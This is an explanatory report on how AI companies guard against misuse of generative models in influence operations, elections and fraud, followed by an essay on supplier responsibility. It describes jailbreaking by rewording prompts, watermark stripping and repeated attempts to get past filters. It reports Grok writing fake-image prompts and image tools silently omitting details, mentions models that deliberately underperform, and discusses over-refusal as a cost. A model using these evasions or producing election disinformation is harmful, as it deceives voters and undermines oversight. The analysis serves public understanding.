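Companies try to prevent misuse of generative models with written rules, trained refusals, automatic filters, account monitoring, bans, shared intelligence and marks that identify AI-made content. These safeguards stop a good deal of crude misuse but do much less against people whose requests look ordinary. Most stop working once a developer lets anyone download the model.

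### Rules, refusals and filters

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a ban on deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds a ban on mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, whether or not they deceive anyone. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for planning, translation and everyday writing. In June, Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI (*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026).

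Engineers use a company's policy to decide what to train the model to refuse, and the company can cite it when closing an account, but the policy alone doesn't stop people who ignore it. Companies can also easily abandon a policy. Before the 2024 elections, the large technology companies made joint promises in Munich about AI and elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that the agreement's website seems to have disappeared and that nobody has recently reported on whether the companies kept their promises.

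Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining requests that break their policies. The model learns a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, so it may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. Writing prompts to exploit this is called "jailbreaking". The model also has little information about who is asking or how the answer will be used.

Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that score a request or an answer for signs of a violation, then block it or flag it for review. A company can adjust a filter much faster than it can retrain a model. It is hard to decide how sensitive to make a filter, because a stricter one catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

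Anthropic tested two of its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong. The scores fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Anthropic wrote and marked these tests itself, but it ran them without the extra monitoring and instructions that Claude has in public use, so the product may do better than the tested models did.

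The lower scores are more relevant because real operators hold long conversations and can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again. Still, a safeguard that evaluates each conversation separately can't detect repeated attempts by the same person across conversations.

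Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person directing each step. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. With safeguards off, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, which no other model in the test managed. Anthropic thinks even these two would need a lot of human direction. But refusals matter more than they did a year or two ago, when a model that didn't refuse would mostly have failed to run a campaign.

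### Watching accounts and closing them

Companies can monitor accounts for patterns across requests that look harmless individually. A marketing student might ask for 50 spontaneous-sounding tweets, but an account that asks for such batches every day, always in praise of the same energy minister, probably doesn't belong to a student. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI found most of the operations described in the earlier sections this way.

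Exposing these operations is slow, however. The Iranian group had been publishing under the names of seven invented journalists since July 2025 when OpenAI exposed them in October 2026. Exposure also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. Bernard notes that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaign that used Google's own generative products. Either there were none, Google missed them, or it left them out.

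A ban ends one account's access to one company's service. The Bangladeshi operator had 29 accounts, and the surveillance system in Mali kept running on another model after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. Banned operators still have to find new accounts and phone numbers and rebuild whatever they had set up, which probably deters a small-time fraudster more than an intelligence service.

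Companies can extend the effect of a ban by sharing indicators, such as web domains and email addresses, that help other companies recognise the same operation. Meta acted against accounts related to the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared what it knew. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so Anthropic decides when to share it.

Platforms share information about known images much more systematically. Kelley and colleagues describe how platforms compute a "perceptual hash" of an illegal picture, a short code that still matches after small changes to the picture, and check new uploads against shared lists of these codes. An industry database of terrorist material held more than 2.3 million hashes in early 2024. The method suited child abuse images because a few hundred thousand of them circulated repeatedly. But a generative model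 can produce a new picture every time, which won't match anything on the list. Propaganda text is even harder to detect this way because there is no agreed list of forbidden articles, and few people would want one.

### Requests that are harmful only in context

Most of what the operators asked for was ordinary work. A Russian-language summary of Moldovan news is useful both to an exile in Chișinău and to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Whether translating a text or building a website is harmful depends on facts that usually don't appear in the request.

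A company could block more misuse by making its filters stricter, but this would mostly affect ordinary users, because there are so many more of them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless.

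Anthropic's test is too small to rule out an error rate like this. Even a model that makes no mistakes on 300 legitimate requests could have a true error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also already sorted the 300 requests as legitimate, whereas the hard cases are ones a careful person couldn't sort without knowing more about the customer.

Companies can use a filter like this to choose which accounts to examine more closely, instead of blocking everything it flags. Most innocent users then avoid a refusal but lose some privacy. For example, the company has to read more of what a journalist writes to determine that they are covering Russian propaganda rather than producing it.

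### The Brennan Center's election tests

Independent tests are valuable because companies otherwise assess their own work. The Brennan Center ran its main study between February and August 2026 and repeated parts of it in the autumn. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of whether chatbots endorse false claims about elections, whether AI tools will fabricate evidence for those claims, and whether chatbots can recognise the fabrications.

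Posing as election deniers, the researchers sent six chatbots claims taken from real social media accounts. In the first results, all six rejected every conspiracy theory, even under repeated pressure. Norden had expected them to give in and flatter the user. They often praised the user's patriotism, but they still presented the facts.

The details were less reliable, and half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. According to Norden, many of the broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

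These falsehoods, about rigged machines and stuffed ballot boxes, were also familiar ones that fact-checkers have answered for years. Norden expects most future claims to be variations on them. That may be true of claims about voting, but it's less true of claims about candidates. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which was linked to Russia. Chatbots are well placed to reject a claim that has already been rebutted many times, but nobody had yet had time to rebut this one.

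In the second test, every AI tool produced at least some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and a raid on people registering voters. The tools sometimes added government seals or real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for. When the team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for such images, most refused, but Grok wrote them, with a note that election disinformation wasn't among its disallowed activities. Norden suspects this came from Grok's published instructions, which listed forbidden subjects but left out elections. Grok later dropped the note but still wrote the prompts.

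Other safeguards were inconsistent. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labelled as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request. Some image tools left out the incriminating detail without saying so instead of refusing, and another company's product would put it back. A refusal in one product does little to prevent misuse if another product will fulfil the request, which is a reason to test all of a company's products together.

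The team repeated the image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company.

| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes produced realistic fakes | Consistently produced cartoons instead |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
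| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The title of that article overstates these changes, since two products became laxer and one became stricter. The tests also don't show how often each tool complied, so they aren't properly comparable with the 2024 tests in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, where four image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases.

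OpenAI now draws any requested scene of election interference as a cartoon-style illustration. This is a sensible rule because it doesn't depend on knowing why someone wants the picture. A satirist can still make a point about ballot fraud, and few people will mistake the result for a news photograph. The rule does little about fake documents, though, because a forger needs only a word processor and a copied letterhead to make one.

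### Marks of origin

The chatbots did worst on the Brennan Center's third test. Most could not tell that an image was AI-made, even when they had produced it themselves. Some described the fakes as real, linked them to actual events and credited them to real photographers. A chatbot has no record of every image it has made, so unless it checks for a hidden mark, it has to guess from appearance, and AI images now look like photographs.

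Companies add two main kinds of hidden mark. One is a record attached to the file under C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record can state which tool made the image and how someone edited it, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record since. But the record is separate from the picture itself, so a screenshot copies only the picture.

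An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID makes changes to the image that people can't see but a matching detector can find. It can survive screenshots and some editing, but it carries less information than a C2PA record. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026 alongside C2PA, and has a public website for checking an image for either mark. For SynthID, the site looks only for marks that come from OpenAI. As Bernard points out, OpenAI acknowledges on the site's help page that a determined person can strip the marks.

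A mark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Suppose an image is equally likely to be AI-made or genuine, half of all AI images carry a readable mark, and no genuine photograph does. Finding no mark lowers the chance that the image is AI-made only from 50% to 33%. The chance would fall further if more companies marked their images, but people who want to deceive can choose a tool that leaves no mark.

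A mark also doesn't show whether content is deceptive. A check for AI would not have flagged the staged video of ballot destruction in Pennsylvania, but it would have flagged the voice of the Californian candidate who openly cloned his own. A real photograph sharpened with an AI tool might also carry a mark, which a politician could use to dismiss the photograph as fake.

Even a perfect mark on an AI-generated image helps only if someone checks for it. Since August, California has required AI companies to put such marks in their images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't check for them. According to Norden, Gemini was the exception. It read the hidden data, did better as a result, and told users that the data was only one piece of evidence. The other companies could presumably do the same fairly soon. Platforms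 are even better placed to check, because they handle images before the audience sees them and could show a label without anyone having to ask.

### Two companies' rules on persuasion

The safeguards described so far apply to models that companies have already decided to release. The largest developers also have frameworks for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI's no longer does.

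The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. Its highest risk level, "Critical", described a model "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. It lists three areas that qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

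Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion because Hackenburg and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the most persuasive replies in their experiments.

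DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before launching such a model to the public, DeepMind must review a detailed case that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. DeepMind said that the level builds on its earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep studying and measuring the risk.

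The two companies seem to disagree mostly about what kind of danger persuasion is. Experiments with tens of thousands of participants have shown that it can be measured. OpenAI's best reason for leaving it out is the last criterion, because opinions usually change slowly and much of a chatbot's effect fades within weeks. The eight-week field experiment found only a tiny effect, which also supports the view that persuasion isn't yet a severe risk. But an election takes place on one day and isn't rerun if voters later return to their earlier opinions. OpenAI could also easily have added persuasion to its list of "research categories", which it created for risks that do not yet meet its criteria, such as models that deliberately underperform.

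In practice, OpenAI's remaining measures can catch people who misuse a model, but none can delay a launch if the model is too persuasive. DeepMind's rule can, at least on paper, but its threshold is so high that none of the campaigns described in the earlier sections would come near it. In April 2026, DeepMind added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks sooner.

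OpenAI has not restored persuasion to the framework since. In August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, but the document dealt with cybersecurity and control of the models and did not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the framework the company was applying.

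### Models that anyone can download

A company can't monitor or ban people who run its open-weight models on their own machines. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid creating disinformation, but Meta can't see whether these users comply. A downloaded model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, though further training by a user may remove them. Watermarks are also much less dependable when the user controls the software that adds them.

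In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam. It instead released a model about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

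OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 gave researchers nine months to look for problems while the company could still decide against publishing the full model. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and GPT-2's writing was weak by today's standards. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of it. A developer can delay access to an ability only until someone else offers it. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 also didn't settle whether a stronger model would be safe to publish.

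Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for measuring marginal risk, the harm people can do with an open model beyond what they can already do with closed models and older tools. Many warnings about open models had shown only that someone could misuse them, which is also true of search engines. The table applies their six-step framework to a contractor who runs fake personas on a downloaded language model.

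| Step | Application to a covert influence operation |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A contractor uses the model to write posts and hold conversations as invented people |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Already considerable: such operations hire staff and use ChatGPT or Claude |
| 3. Assess the defences without open models | Platforms remove coordinated accounts, and developers of closed models refuse requests, monitor accounts and ban users |
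| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Chinese operators used locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, and researchers made a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders can respond | Platforms can still act on suspicious behaviour in public, but have less to go on in private conversations |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainty | Audiences remain hard to reach, and investigators see few of the operations that use only open models |

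For public posts, the added risk from open models looks small. Closed models already write such posts well despite their safeguards, and platforms can still remove the fake accounts. The main loss is the kind of intelligence OpenAI gained when a participant in the Chinese police campaign used ChatGPT.

The added risk is probably larger for long private conversations, such as those in which the MEK network impersonated an activist. The model takes over the labour of conversing, which used to limit such operations, and the developer of a closed model may be the only outsider able to see the conversations. This judgement is uncertain because the operations that would test it are the least likely to be discovered.

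The answer is different for other kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models did add considerable risk of sexual images of real people, and that defending against it would be hard. Such an image can do damage without a large audience, for example by circulating within a single school.

The framework is a clear improvement on listing everything a model might do, but its results depend on the baseline. Each open model adds to what people "can already do", so the next one can look acceptable if it increases the harm only a little. If ten successive releases each raised the harm by 5%, every one of them might pass, and the harm would end up 63% higher. Developers and regulators could avoid this by also comparing each release with what people could do on a fixed date, but they still could not withdraw the models already in circulation.

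## Does a wrongdoer's free choice relieve the company that supplied the tool?

When people used Grok to digitally undress strangers in January 2026, X replied that users who break the law are responsible for what they do. Hardly anyone disputes that, but people disagree about whether the user's responsibility means the company has none.

Suppose a man pays a few dollars for a voice-cloning service. He uploads a clip of a student from social media, phones the student's grandmother in the copied voice and begs for bail money. She sends him $10,000. Nobody at the company has heard of him or wanted this to happen. The company's defence has four premises:

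1. The software is neutral. It can narrate an audiobook or deceive a grandmother, and only the use is right or wrong.
2. The man acted freely and knew what he was doing, so he caused the loss and the company did not.
3. If this company had not supplied the tool, another would have.
4. Restrictions that might have stopped him would also have burdened honest customers.

Critics reply that a company can be complicit in a wrong it doesn't want, that it must guard against misuse it can foresee, that its design choices make some uses easier than others, and that anyone who profits from a risk should bear some of the cost.

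### Neutral tools and the people who design them

The philosopher Joseph Pitt is the best-known defender of the view that tools are neutral. Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argues that technological objects do not contain values. He thinks that if they did, we should be able to find them there. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reports that Pitt imagines looking for a value in the plans of a road bridge. The plans give heights and depths, and the bridge itself is bricks and stone. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain, since a university football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a future career to the players.

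Pitt chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses had built overpasses on Long Island too low for buses. This supposedly kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute the history, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Miller also discusses city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by don't notice what the bars do, and Miller thinks this is partly why such designs work so well. A value can therefore be present in an object even if few people would notice it.

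Under a test Miller proposes, an object embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. An app built only to undress people in photographs would presumably pass, but general voice-cloning software would not, because the features used to deceive a grandmother also let a patient who is losing the ability to speak keep a familiar voice. The test therefore doesn't show that the man's tool embodies fraud, but it doesn't prove the tool neutral either, because Miller leaves open that an object could embody a value without passing.

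The complaint against the cloning company concerns a safeguard it left out, which the idea of an affordance helps explain. Klenk uses the term for the way an object's features make certain actions natural for its users, as a chair's shape and stability make it natural to sit on. A voice-cloning page that accepts any recording makes it as easy to copy a stranger's voice as your own. A page that first requires the speaker to read out a random sentence makes copying your own voice slightly slower and copying a stranger's much harder. The company chose which page to offer, even though the page itself has no intentions.

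Pitt's thesis is about objects, but supplying an object is an act, and it can be wrong even if the object is neutral. A kitchen knife is a neutral tool, but it is still wrong to hand one to a man who has just said he will stab his brother. With an online service, the company keeps the tool and runs it itself. Its own computers made the false recording when the user asked for it.

### The free act in the middle

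If someone commits a stabbing with a knife from a restaurant table, we would not say that the waiter who laid the table caused it. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained such judgments in a 1959 book. When we trace a harm back through its necessary conditions, we normally stop at the last voluntary act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes their condition that the act be "free, deliberate, and informed". An act falls short if, for example, the person lacked relevant knowledge or acted under duress, but the man who phoned the grandmother has no such excuse.

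People do seem to think this way. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers uses experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's principles about choice and abnormal events are well founded as accounts of common sense. The House of Lords applied the same idea to a supplier in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man gave a drug user a syringe of heroin and the user injected himself and died. It held that the supplier had not caused the death, because an informed adult had decided to inject. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving the next dose is an odd model of free choice. That objection is much weaker when the person using the tool is a fraudster.

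However, Hart and Honoré made exceptions to the free-choice rule that matter for suppliers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* sets out two. One covers people who bribe or persuade someone else to act, and the other covers "providing an opportunity, known to be commonly exploited, for doing harm". The notes give the example of leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts. The thief acts freely, but the person who left the car unlocked is still partly responsible for the loss. So Hart and Honoré would not automatically excuse the cloning company. They would want to know how often people use such services for fraud, which the company is better placed than most to find out.

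The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the idea that an act must belong either to the person who did it or to someone who influenced it. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he considered how strongly the earlier person influenced the later act and how predictable that act was. In one British case, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who later chose euthanasia in Belgium after doctors ruled out any improvement. His decision was careful and informed, but the article argues that it doesn't break the link between the attacker and his death, because the attack could hardly have influenced his decision more strongly. The jury evidently disagreed and did not convict her of murder.

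For suppliers, Feinberg's two considerations conflict. The cloning company did nothing to push the man, whose own greed explains what he did, but it could expect somebody to use its service that way. Expectability seems the better guide here because suppliers can use it to decide what precautions to take, and those precautions are worth taking whether or not the supplier encouraged the misuse.

Holding the company responsible does not make the wrongdoer less guilty. A hired killer does the same thing to the victim as a killer who acts alone, and he is no less to blame because the person who paid him is also to blame. How to divide blame among several parties is a separate question, but the total need not be fixed, so blaming one party more need not mean blaming another less.

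### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In 2014, the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the source of the gas "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. AI companies can support it with real examples. Two researchers published a copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model, and Mali's surveillance system kept running on another model after Anthropic banned its builder.

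Jonathan Glover took the argument seriously because he thought consequences decide what is right. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that somebody else will take it if he refuses. Glover separates the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. People often confuse the two.

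Glover uses a story to answer the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has done anyone noticeable harm, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company whose model writes one spam message in a thousand cannot treat its share of the nuisance as zero.

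The bean example doesn't help if another company would have cloned the student's voice, because the grandmother then loses $10,000 either way. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises Glover's view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But Glover thinks few acts are like this once we count their side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do something useful instead, and can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Refusing also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Some side effects grow as more people act, as when each person who sells a currency gives others a reason to sell. Glover admits that side effects won't always favour refusal. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could achieve a great deal by refusing, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might achieve nothing.

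The largest AI developers are more like Russell than the obscure scientist, because when one of them adopts a safeguard, its competitors can no longer easily call it impractical. The fiftieth company to offer voice cloning can say more truthfully that its refusal would change nothing, which is awkward because that company may well be the most careless.

Christensen doubts that supplying weapons makes no difference as often as sellers claim. Another seller can push prices down, so that buyers get more weapons. Customers also usually choose a supplier because it is better or cheaper, so a seller should presume that its product makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. Some AI misuse fits this pattern well. One participant in the Chinese police programme went to ChatGPT for help even though the programme had its own locally run models, presumably because ChatGPT did the job better.

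Suppose the harm would have happened even without the company's tool. Christensen describes an example by Victor Tadros in which a traveller named Jim kills a villager whom a soldier was about to kill, and the soldier rewards him with some jellybeans. The villager is no worse off, but Jim has surely done wrong. Christensen points out an important difference between Jim and a company that takes a fraudster's subscription fee. Jim means to kill and is rewarded only if he does, whereas the company gets its fee even if the intended victim hangs up.

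Christensen then sketches a reply that doesn't depend on intention, which is that treating other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for gain is disrespectful. A funeral director also earns money from misfortune, but by making it easier to bear. A firm that sells fraud detection is like the funeral director, while a firm that knowingly sells to fraudsters because somebody else would is not. This reply is persuasive against a seller who knows what the customer intends, but it applies less to one who has thousands of customers and no idea which are dishonest.

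Many people would refuse to take part in wrongdoing, whatever others do. Glover discusses this as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the novelist's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him. He admires people who live by it but thinks it can lead them to put their own innocence above other people's lives. The Canadian oil company Talisman left Sudan after campaigners objected that oil money was paying for the government's war. It sold its stake to an Indian state company that was less open to pressure over human rights, so leaving may not have helped the Sudanese.

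An AI company can use the same reasoning to justify staying in a market that laxer rivals would otherwise take over. But this defence works only if the company is more careful than its rivals, so it cannot excuse leaving out a safeguard.

### Helping without sharing the aim

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint act are accountable for it even if their own part made no difference. His examples include the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome. A participant need not care about the goal, but must intend to play a part in the act. Kutz's argument applies more easily to a contractor who builds fake personas for a client than to a company with a million anonymous subscribers.

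In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that someone can be complicit by contributing to a wrong they knew or should have known about, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. They think sharing that purpose makes the complicity worse.

A tool can also contribute to a harm when the wrongdoer could have found another. *Causation in the Law*, a reference entry with the same title as Hart and Honoré's book, explains a test for this. A factor contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The man, his phone, the cloning service and the grandmother's trust were together enough for the fraud. Without the service, the rest would not have been enough, even though he could have found another service. Under the same test, the entry counts someone who sells a gun to a murderer as a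 contributor, even if the murderer could have got one elsewhere. Hart and Honoré, however, were reluctant to call such help straightforwardly causal.

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether a supplier is excused because someone else would have supplied the tool. If all that matters is how much better off the victim would have been without the supplier, this is a good excuse whenever it is true. If the supplier's part in the harm also matters, it is at most a partial excuse. The second view is closer to how people judge a getaway driver, whom they would not acquit just because the gang had another driver available.

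Complicity is easiest to establish once a supplier knows about a particular wrong. If the grandmother's bank reports the man's account and the company leaves it open, his next victim has a strong complaint against the company. With Grok's sexualised images and the Chinese dating apps, the exchanges sometimes contained signs of harm. Perhaps no employee read them, so saying that anyone at either company knew would be misleading. But each company could have set up its system to alert someone.

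### Misuse that a company can foresee

Before anyone reports misuse, the company knows only that some of its customers will be dishonest. Critics say this knowledge is enough to create a duty of care, which requires the company to take reasonable precautions against harm to others. The entry *Causation in the Law* describes a well-known British case in which a government department took young offenders on a trip to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. The court held the department responsible partly because such behaviour by young offenders is rather predictable.

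A duty of care requires an available precaution as well as a foreseeable harm, and the precaution has to be reasonable given the burden it puts on everyone else. Foreseeability isn't enough by itself, because nearly all misuse is predictable in this general sense. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be fairly sure that somebody will use one in a crime, and if predictability were enough, nobody could sell knives. The department differs from the knife-maker because it could have supervised the offenders.

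The most serious part of the company's defence is that restrictions also burden legitimate users. An overcautious chatbot refuses a novelist's scene about a con artist or a researcher's question about propaganda. These people have done nothing wrong, and they far outnumber the criminals. Glover's example of the beans applies to them too, since a small inconvenience to each of a hundred thousand customers still counts even if no single customer minds much.

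As an invented example, suppose the cloning company has 100,000 customers and adds a check that asks the speaker to read out a sentence. If the check takes each customer two minutes, that is about 3,300 hours, or $100,000 at $30 an hour. Ten customers are fraudsters, and the check stops five of them. Each of the five would have taken $10,000 from each of four people, so the check prevents $200,000 in losses, twice its cost, and is worth having.

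If half of the fraud the check stops moves to another service, the check prevents only $100,000 in losses and barely pays for itself. The availability of other services therefore reduces the benefit of a precaution. It would remove the benefit entirely only if every fraudster could switch at no cost, and in that case the companies would have a good reason to adopt the check together.

The calculation leaves out the grandmother's fear and shame, which would strengthen the case for the check. It also leaves out the satirist who wants to imitate a politician and will never get the politician's consent. The check would effectively ban that imitation, so the company might need an exception for obvious parody.

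The company may also be responsible because it collects fees from its customers, including the fraudsters, while the grandmother bears the loss and gets nothing from the service. The law already makes some people answer for harm they didn't cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrongs. The company might object that it would pass the cost on to honest customers. Passing it on seems fair up to a point, since those customers benefit from the service and the grandmother does not.

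But this is a reason for compensation, which is different from blame. The MIT notes point out that the person best placed to compensate a victim may not be the one most to blame. The argument also needs a limit, because the makers of phones and word processors profit too. A reasonable limit is the extra risk the product creates, which is tiny for a word processor and may be large for a voice cloner.

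### Three suppliers compared

Both sides repeatedly appeal to four facts: what the supplier knew or could easily have found out, how much its product contributed to the harm, whether a precaution was available, and how much it would have burdened other people. The table shows how these facts apply to three kinds of supplier.

| | Word processor on the user's own computer | General chatbot whose company monitors and bans abusers | Voice-cloning service with no consent check |
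|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Cannot see what anyone writes | Can examine prompts and spot patterns across an account | Knows that fraudsters want such tools, but not whose voice a customer has uploaded |
| Contribution | Small, since pen and paper would do | Moderate to large, since it writes, translates and holds conversations | Large, since few people can imitate a stranger |
| Precaution | Practically none | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Asking the speaker to read out a random sentence |
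| Cost to others | Everyone's letters would have to be open to inspection | Some lost privacy and some wrongly refused requests | A couple of minutes for most people, much more for a few |

If someone uses a word processor to write fraudulent letters, their free choice relieves the company that made it of almost all responsibility. That excuse would be weaker if the company added an AI assistant that drafted the letters on the company's servers, because the company would then contribute more to the fraud and know more about it.

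The wrongdoer's free choice does not relieve the cloning service of responsibility, because the service made a serious wrong much easier, could have expected it and left out a simple precaution. But this doesn't make the service responsible for every fraud committed with its product. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes an unlicensed, uninsured driver who was driving carefully when another car swerved into his path and its driver was killed. Britain's Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death, because nothing was wrong with the way he drove. Similarly, if the student had been part of the plot and would willingly have read out the sentence, the missing check would not have contributed to the grandmother's loss.

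The chatbot is the hardest case. The company that runs it deserves credit for its safeguards and should not be held responsible for every fraudster who gets past them. But it can still be at fault if it ignores warnings, acts slowly or leaves a gap that it could easily have closed.

Companies also have an incentive not to monitor their accounts, because a company that does so learns about more wrongdoing and may therefore look more complicit than a competitor that never checks. Christensen argues that an official who approves an arms sale without consulting the evidence acts wrongly, even if the evidence would have supported the sale. This suggests that a company's ignorance should not count in its favor if it could reasonably have found out.

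### Guns, printing presses, medicines and social media

The neutrality argument is most familiar from debates about guns. The slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, is that people do the killing. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts this with the view that a society full of guns differs from one that strictly controls them. Some philosophers add that holding a gun changes the person who holds it. Miller, who carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, says it felt like a heavy broomstick, but quotes a man from the South Bronx who felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. Whether easy voice cloning tempts people who would otherwise have stayed honest is similarly a question for research.

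The comparison with gun makers is too harsh on chatbot companies because people buy weapons mainly to affect others, whereas most people use chatbots for ordinary work. But it is also too lenient, because a company that runs a chatbot can often examine a conversation and close the account, while a gun maker cannot watch each shot or disable a weapon it has sold. The comparison fits developers of open-weight models better, since they also lose control once someone has a copy.

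People who worry about censorship often compare chatbots to printing presses. Rulers who licensed presses used that power against critics, and a company that decides which political texts its chatbot may write has similar power. But a chatbot composes the text, whereas a printer reproduces the customer's words. A chatbot can also decline to invent a news story and still help the same person with a speech, while closing a press silences everyone who uses it.

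People who want stricter rules often compare AI with medicines, which companies must test before selling. The comparison works reasonably well for harm to a chatbot's own user, such as a teenager who becomes dependent on a companion. It works less well for fraud and propaganda, because the victim never chose to take the product and the person misusing it deliberately evades the safeguards, for example by opening a new account under another name. Most people also wouldn't accept needing a prescription to use AI for everyday tasks such as writing an email. Painkillers that people divert for illegal resale are a closer match. A manufacturer can't see who takes each pill, but it can notice when a small-town pharmacy orders far more than its customers could need.

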